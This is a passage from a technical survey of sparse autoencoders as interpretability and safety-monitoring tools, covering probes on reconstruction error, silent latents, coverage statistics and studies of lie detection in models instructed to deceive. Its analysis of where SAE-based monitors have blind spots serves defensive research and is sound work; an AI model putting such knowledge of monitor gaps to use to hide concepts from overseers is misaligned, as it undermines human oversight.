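No study has varied both the training data and the activation rule in the same detection test, so we can't directly compare the size of their effects. But changing the data while keeping the rule fixed had a visible effect, while the comparison of eight designs on the same data found no reliable difference.

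### Detecting known concepts and discovering new ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these tests measure SAEs on the wrong task. In a detection test, the researcher names the concept in advance and so can train a probe for it. The probe also has more information to use, since an SAE's reconstruction contains less than the original activation. They cite another large comparison, with 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, in which logistic regression, prompting and two other methods detected concepts better than SAE latents.

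In their view, SAEs are more useful when researchers don't yet know which concept they are looking for, such as when they ask which properties of a reply make people prefer it. One project searched SAE latents for such properties in the human ratings used to train language models and found that the raters often favoured toxic replies. A linear probe for toxicity could have confirmed this, but only after someone thought to check for it.

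Unreliable latents are also less of a problem for discovering concepts than for detecting them. Peng and colleagues note that once researchers have used a latent to identify a concept, they can label examples of the concept directly and stop using the latent. A latent that fires on only 20% of veiled threats is a poor detector, but those cases may be enough to show a safety team what to look for. The team can then label more examples and train a probe.

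An activation rule can therefore affect alarms and discovery differently. Absorption, or a threshold that removes weak signals, reduces an alarm's recall but may leave enough strong cases for discovery. A concept with no latent is a bigger problem for discovery, because nobody will train a probe for a concept they haven't noticed. Tests with known labels provide little evidence of how often this happens.

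Marks sees a further use between detection and discovery, for cases where people know which concept they want to monitor but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, they may lack examples that separate what a model believes from what it expects a person to believe. A latent learned without labels might still separate the two. A reply questioned whether this problem would often arise if people put as much effort into making data as into interpretability. In the deception study, labels for one kind of lie did not produce a reliable detector for another, which gives Marks's concern some support.

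### How developers use SAE latents

Developers have mostly used SAE latents to investigate models, with people or other models checking the results. The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes Anthropic's experiments with SAE latents as one of several practical tools for investigating behaviour. The monitor described in the Claude Mythos Preview system card was closer to detection because it started from a list of named concepts.

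*White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, adds that the dictionary came from a layer about two thirds of the way through an already fine-tuned version of the model. Anthropic also used gradients to estimate which latents influenced the model's output. This helps separate latents that affect what the model does from those that only respond to the topic of a conversation.

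*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes running safety training data through an SAE, looking for safety-related latents that the data did not activate, and generating new examples to cover them. The aim was to teach the model to refuse unusual harmful requests that broad, human-designed categories had missed. This method can find gaps only for concepts that already have a latent.

After the harmful-intent study and similar results elsewhere, Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They would still use SAEs for tasks such as debugging datasets, but they recommended linear probes for monitoring unsafe behaviour with little compute.

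## Methods for finding the concepts a dictionary does not read

A safety team with labelled examples of a concept can also train linear probes on different parts of the SAE's computation to find the step at which the concept disappears.

### Four probes for one concept

The team splits its labelled messages into a training half and a test half. It then trains the same kind of classifier separately on each of four inputs: the raw activation, the reconstruction, the reconstruction error, and the readings of a few latents chosen using the training half. The messages, tokens and training settings must be the same for all four, or a difference in results could come from the method rather than from the information in the inputs.

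This table shows four possible outcomes, with invented AUROC values:

| Concept | Raw activation | Reconstruction | Error | Best five latents | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for malware | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.96 | Readable |
| Flattery | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.73 | Spread over many latents |
| Veiled threats | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.66 | Left out of the reconstruction |
| Sarcasm | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Not linearly present at this layer |

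For veiled threats, the probe on the raw activations scores 0.97, so the activations contain the concept. The probe on the reconstruction scores only 0.74 and the probe on the error scores 0.95, so most of the signal is in the error. Adding more latents to the alarm probably won't help much. The team can check this by training one more probe on all the latent readings at once, because two inputs can have different readings but nearly the same reconstruction.

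The reconstruction retains information about flattery, but no set of five latents detects it well. The harmful-intent tests on Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern on familiar prompts. A larger set of latents might detect flattery, and a probe certainly would. Changing the dictionary will not help detect sarcasm, but using another layer or a nonlinear classifier might.

A probe can score high on the error even when the dictionary reads the concept. If an L1 penalty shrinks a reading from 1 to 0.8, a fifth of the concept's strength always stays in the error. The error also contains less of everything else, so a probe may detect that fifth easily. Only a high score on the error together with a low score on the reconstruction suggests that the dictionary missed the concept. If both scores are low but the score on the raw activation is high, the error and the reconstruction may each hold some of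 the signal, along with noise that cancels when they are added.

It is better to choose latents for the fourth probe by their readings on labelled examples than by how closely their decoder directions match the raw probe's weights, because a latent can match closely and rarely fire. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a probe that separated true from false statements on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Removing the 16 best-aligned latents changed the probe's score by 16%. Removing 16 latents chosen by both alignment and readings changed it by 40%, and the two sets shared only three latents.

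### Telling a silenced latent from a missing one

When the reconstruction omits a concept, the dictionary may have no latent for it, or the activation rule may be setting a suitable latent to zero. Comparing the latent's pre-activation with its output after the rule is applied can distinguish these cases.

Suppose the best latent for veiled threats fires on 20% of them and never on harmless messages. Its reading then has an AUROC of 0.60 (0.2 + 0.8/2), because it ranks 20% of the threats above every harmless message and ties on the other 80%, and a tie counts as half. If the pre-activation has an AUROC of 0.93, the rule is removing a usable signal, and the team can base the alarm on the pre-activation instead. If the pre-activation also scores 0.60, it ranks the remaining threats no better than chance, and changing the threshold won't help.

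This comparison works only for one latent or a small group of latents, because a probe on all the pre-activations amounts to a probe on the raw activation.

The team can also use the missed messages to find out why the latent did not fire. With JumpReLU or BatchTopK, it can check how far each score fell below the fixed threshold. With TopK, it should check the latent's rank. If the latent typically ranks 70th when k is 64, TopK is dropping it because other latents score higher on the same token. Absorption can look like a missing latent, so the team should also check which latents do fire on the missed messages.

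### How many examples a silent latent needs

A latent that fires on a share p of a concept's examples will stay silent on n independent examples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest firing rate that is still plausible after a silent test:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a latent doesn't fire on any of 300 examples, its firing rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. With 30 examples the upper bound is 9.5%, and with 8 it is 31%. The same bounds apply to the miss rate of a latent that fires on every example.

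The examples have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one threat may provide little more evidence than a single example. The limit also applies only to the kind of message sampled, so a limit calculated from English examples does not apply to French messages. Running the dictionary on ordinary text is a slow way to collect examples, because a concept that appears on one token in a million would need 300 million tokens to appear 300 times.

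### What the reconstruction error contains

Probing the error shows whether it contains one chosen concept. To learn what else it contains, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well a linear function of the activation could predict the error. If a dictionary ignores a group of directions, the error contains the activation's component along them, which is a linear function of the activation.

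Engels and colleagues examined JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 and TopK dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. The linear prediction of the error had an R² between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the dictionary. Shrinkage would make the predicted error parallel to the activation, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5, so shrinkage was not the main cause. Engels and colleagues conclude that about half of the error is predictable, but Shi and colleagues point out that the R² is an average over the error's individual coordinates, not the share of the total error that the prediction explains.

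The predictable part of the error seems to contain more of the concepts that a dictionary could still learn. In the middle layers, this part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same at a given L0. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part. These SAEs missed 54% of the variance in the predictable part and 59% in the unpredictable part, and latents from the predictable part were slightly easier to interpret. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best readings reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the unpredictable part. The unpredictable part may therefore come from structure that sparse sums of directions can't represent well.

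*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the idea that some of the reconstruction error consists of concepts the dictionary did not learn. Dictionaries trained only on clinical text reconstructed such text with less error than the general Gemma Scope dictionaries did, and the remaining error was less linearly predictable.

Width alone may not be enough. Shi and colleagues quote a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

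share of variance missed = 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

By this formula, a dictionary with n = 16,384 latents misses 31% of the variance, one with a million misses 22%, and a dictionary of any size misses at least 18.6%. The last figure is extrapolated far beyond the dictionaries tested, so it isn't a proven limit.

The size of an SAE's reconstruction error doesn't show how important its contents are. *ScopeSAE* (2026) separates the error into a part aligned with the model's next-token prediction and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the aligned part back to the reconstruction lowered the prediction loss by 0.11, but adding the perpendicular part raised it by 0.33. Much of what that SAE discarded therefore didn't help predict the next token. It could still include concepts worth monitoring, such as a plan that affects the output only many tokens later.

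A small component can also have a large effect. In an intervention that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers swapped a component holding about 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance for the matching component of another concept. The new concept then appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else. A dictionary that explains 93% of the variance could therefore, in principle, miss the component that most affects the model's answers.

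### Pairs of inputs that differ in one respect

Another way to look for blind spots is to change one detail of a sentence and measure how much the readings change. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, developed this test for errors that could matter in medicine, such as confusing 3 doses with 8. If z is the list of readings for the original sentence and z′ the list for the changed one, the response is

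D = ‖z′ − z‖ / ‖z‖

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A response of zero means that every latent has the same reading for both sentences, so no monitor that uses only those readings can tell them apart.

Balogh groups the pairs into families, such as negations or number changes, and summarises each family's K responses in two ways. The lower tail, L20, is the mean of the smallest fifth. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the responses are:

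G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Dᵢ − Dⱼ| / (2K² × mean response)

For responses of 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40, the lower tail is 0.02 and the Gini coefficient is 0.38. If all five responses were 0.02, the Gini coefficient would be zero even though the readings would have hardly changed for any pair. A low Gini coefficient is therefore reassuring only if the lower tail is high enough.

Balogh trained dictionaries with 4,096 latents on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B and tested them on 600 pairs from 16 families. One version used ReLU with L1 and another used JumpReLU. A third added the Gini coefficient of the responses to the L1 training loss, which rewards the dictionary for responding evenly. The table shows average differences from the ordinary L1 version over three random seeds:

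| Model | JumpReLU: lower tail | JumpReLU: Gini | Added term: lower tail | Added term: Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.0001 | −0.0009 | +0.056 | −0.292 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.0005 | −0.0001 | +0.130 | −0.232 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.0005 | +0.0001 | +0.132 | −0.243 |

The L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries had almost identical weak spots, but they may not have had time to diverge. They were trained for only 5,000 steps of 64 examples each, far less than the *SAEBench* dictionaries. Balogh did not test TopK or BatchTopK.

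The added term strengthened the weakest responses without harming reconstruction of ordinary web text. It had a similar effect on 72 kinds of change that were not used in training. However, when Balogh divided each response by the size of the change in the underlying activation, the weakest of these relative responses became weaker in all three models, so the improvement depends on how one measures the response.

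A larger response is useful only if it helps a monitor distinguish the sentences. On sentence templates absent from training, a probe for negation on Qwen scored an AUROC of 1.00 with raw activations, 0.85 with the L1 dictionary's readings and 0.91 with the added term. The added term therefore recovered some of the information that the ordinary dictionary lost. Balogh also tested whether real changes in meaning moved the readings further than harmless rewording did. The AUROC for separating the two rose by 0.037 on Gemma and 0.048 on Qwen, while the change on GPT-2 was −0.010, too small to distinguish from zero.

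Other tests showed no benefit or some harm. Probes for the number of doses scored 0.04 to 0.16 lower with the added term, probably because the ordinary dictionary already represented the digits well. When Balogh applied the term only to negation on Qwen, the AUROC of one negation probe fell from 1.00 to 0.81. A team should therefore use the paired test to find weak spots, then check with a labelled probe whether a change in training helped.

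### Whether a well-matched latent fires

The earlier example of latents that match their concept's direction but never fire comes from Bal's *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which used a toy network that stored 22 concepts in eight dimensions. Bal trained TopK dictionaries with 128 latents, presented each concept alone, and checked whether the latent with the closest direction fired. Bal also removed the latent (ablation) and forced it on (steering) to see whether the network's output for that concept changed more than its outputs for other concepts.

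In a deliberately poor dictionary with k = 13, the best-matching latent never fired for 17 of the 22 concepts (77%). Bal's abstract and the summary by Shi and colleagues describe these latents as having closely matching directions, but only one of the 17 had a cosine similarity above the usual cut-off of 0.90. The other 16 had poorly matching directions and also never fired.

In a more controlled rerun, 18 of the 22 concepts had a closely matching latent with k = 13, but 3 of those latents never fired. In a good dictionary with k = 4, all 22 concepts had a close match, but 2 of the matching latents never fired, despite cosine similarities above 0.999. The original experiment found only about 2 close matches with k = 13, so exact counts from a single run are unreliable.

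Each of the two silent latents in the good dictionary was shared by two concepts that the toy network stored in opposite directions, but it fired only for the one in the positive direction. Bal's matching method ignored the sign, so it counted the latent as a near-perfect match for both.

These latents could still steer the concept they failed to detect. Forcing one of them to a negative value raised the output for the undetected concept 310 times as much as it changed the others on average. Across the five opposite pairs in the two dictionaries, this ratio ranged from 143 to 310, while removing the latent had no effect. A successful steering experiment therefore doesn't show that a latent will detect the concept. A team can easily find this problem by checking whether one latent matches two concepts with opposite signs, or by running labelled examples through the encoder and counting how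 often the latent fires.

In real models too, a latent can detect a concept without strongly influencing behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues removed small groups of latents from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B while the model, instructed to deceive, judged statements true or false. Removing 16 latents that were both aligned with the truth probe and influential on the output reversed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that were only aligned with the probe reversed 6%, and removing random latents reversed 1%. As with probes, the distinction between detection and influence matters more for explaining an answer than for raising an alarm.

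Bal also tested a published dictionary for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, ranging from astronomy to beekeeping. Only seven had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the estimated concept direction. One of those seven latents never fired, but each concept had only eight positive prompts, so by the formula above it could still fire on up to 31% of the concept's appearances. The 76 concepts without a match aren't necessarily blind spots either, because direction estimates from so few prompts are noisy.

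### A guarantee about average predictions

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derived a statistical guarantee for dictionaries, but it covers the language model's predictions and not individual concepts. They replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions and let the rest of the model continue from there. They also restrict the dictionary to latents that fired on a calibration sample. The model's average loss on new text then satisfies

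model's loss ≤ loss with the reconstruction + reconstruction gap + Δη

The reconstruction gap is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the unrestricted dictionary. η is the share of new inputs that need a latent outside the calibration sample, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The full theorem adds margins for sampling error, which shrink as the test set grows.

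For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the three terms were 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits. With 10,000 test sequences, the sampling margins raised the total to 7.92 bits. Guessing uniformly among all tokens gives 16.97 bits, so the bound is informative by the paper's standard. Testing the model directly gives a tighter bound of 5.50 bits, but going through the dictionary tests whether the reconstruction preserves enough information to support any bound.

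At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the three terms alone exceeded 16.97 bits, so no amount of test data could make the bound informative. At layer 8, the reconstruction changed the model's top prediction on almost every token. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 largest readings in every dictionary, regardless of its training rule, which may have contributed to these failures.

The guarantee explicitly excludes the meaning and causal role of any latent. It also can't rule out a blind spot for a rare concept. If the dictionary completely omitted a concept that appears on one token in a million, the average loss would rise by only 17 millionths of a bit, even with the largest possible loss on each of those tokens.

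### Concepts nobody has named

All the methods so far start from a named concept, a chosen change to a sentence or an average over all text. To find an unknown concept, a team can train several dictionaries with different rules and random seeds and look for latents that appear in only one. For example, if a JumpReLU latent fires on veiled insults and has no counterpart in a TopK dictionary, the team can label the messages it fires on as positive examples for the four-probe test on the TopK dictionary.

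The probe test is necessary because a missing counterpart may mean only that the other dictionary represents the concept differently. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK dictionaries can perfectly reconstruct inputs that vary along a single direction v. For example, two latents can each lie 80 degrees from v, on opposite sides. When both have a reading of 2.88, their sideways components cancel and they sum to v. Another dictionary can do the same with a sideways direction perpendicular to the first. Latents from the two dictionaries then have a cosine similarity of only 0.03, but they fire on the same inputs, so comparing their readings would reveal the match.

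Dictionaries can agree with each other and still miss the same concepts, because all of them are trained to favour common ones. Suppose one dictionary makes 800 concepts readable, another makes 750 readable, and 600 are readable in both. If the dictionaries missed concepts independently, there would be about 800 × 750 / 600 = 1,000 concepts in total. The two dictionaries cover 950 between them, so about 50 would be missing from both. But if they tend to miss the same rare concepts, the number missing from both could be far higher.

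Reading inputs with unusually large reconstruction errors may also reveal a shared topic or style that no latent represents. However, Engels and colleagues found that large and small dictionaries mostly have high errors on the same passages, and that a linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Ranking inputs by error will therefore mostly return passages that are hard for every dictionary. It may be more useful to look for errors larger than this function predicts, or to train a second dictionary on the errors and read the examples that activate its latents.

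Even then, a faint concept is hard to find. An omitted concept with a strength of 1 adds only about 1 to the error's squared length, which might usually be about 20 and vary by 4 from token to token. If the concept is also rare, the few affected inputs won't stand out.

A team can estimate coverage by testing concepts that played no part in training or choosing the dictionary. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for a vision model, testing whether an SAE trained without labels recovers labelled objects in photographs. An ordinary ReLU SAE recovered these concepts better than older methods such as clustering, but only about 26% of them met the study's standard for coverage. For language models, a team could draw concepts at random from a long list of harms. If it drew 300 and all were readable, it could be 95% confident that less than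 about 1% of the list was unreadable. The result would not extend to harms missing from the list, which are probably rarer or more unusual.

Perfect reconstruction wouldn't prove that a dictionary reads every concept. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders (2025)* derives a gap between the loss an SAE minimises and its error in recovering the true concepts. In general, an SAE can reach its lowest loss without recovering every concept perfectly. The gap disappears when it does recover them all perfectly, which is possible when concepts are extremely sparse. Researchers can measure the recovery error directly only when they already know the true concepts, as in synthetic data.
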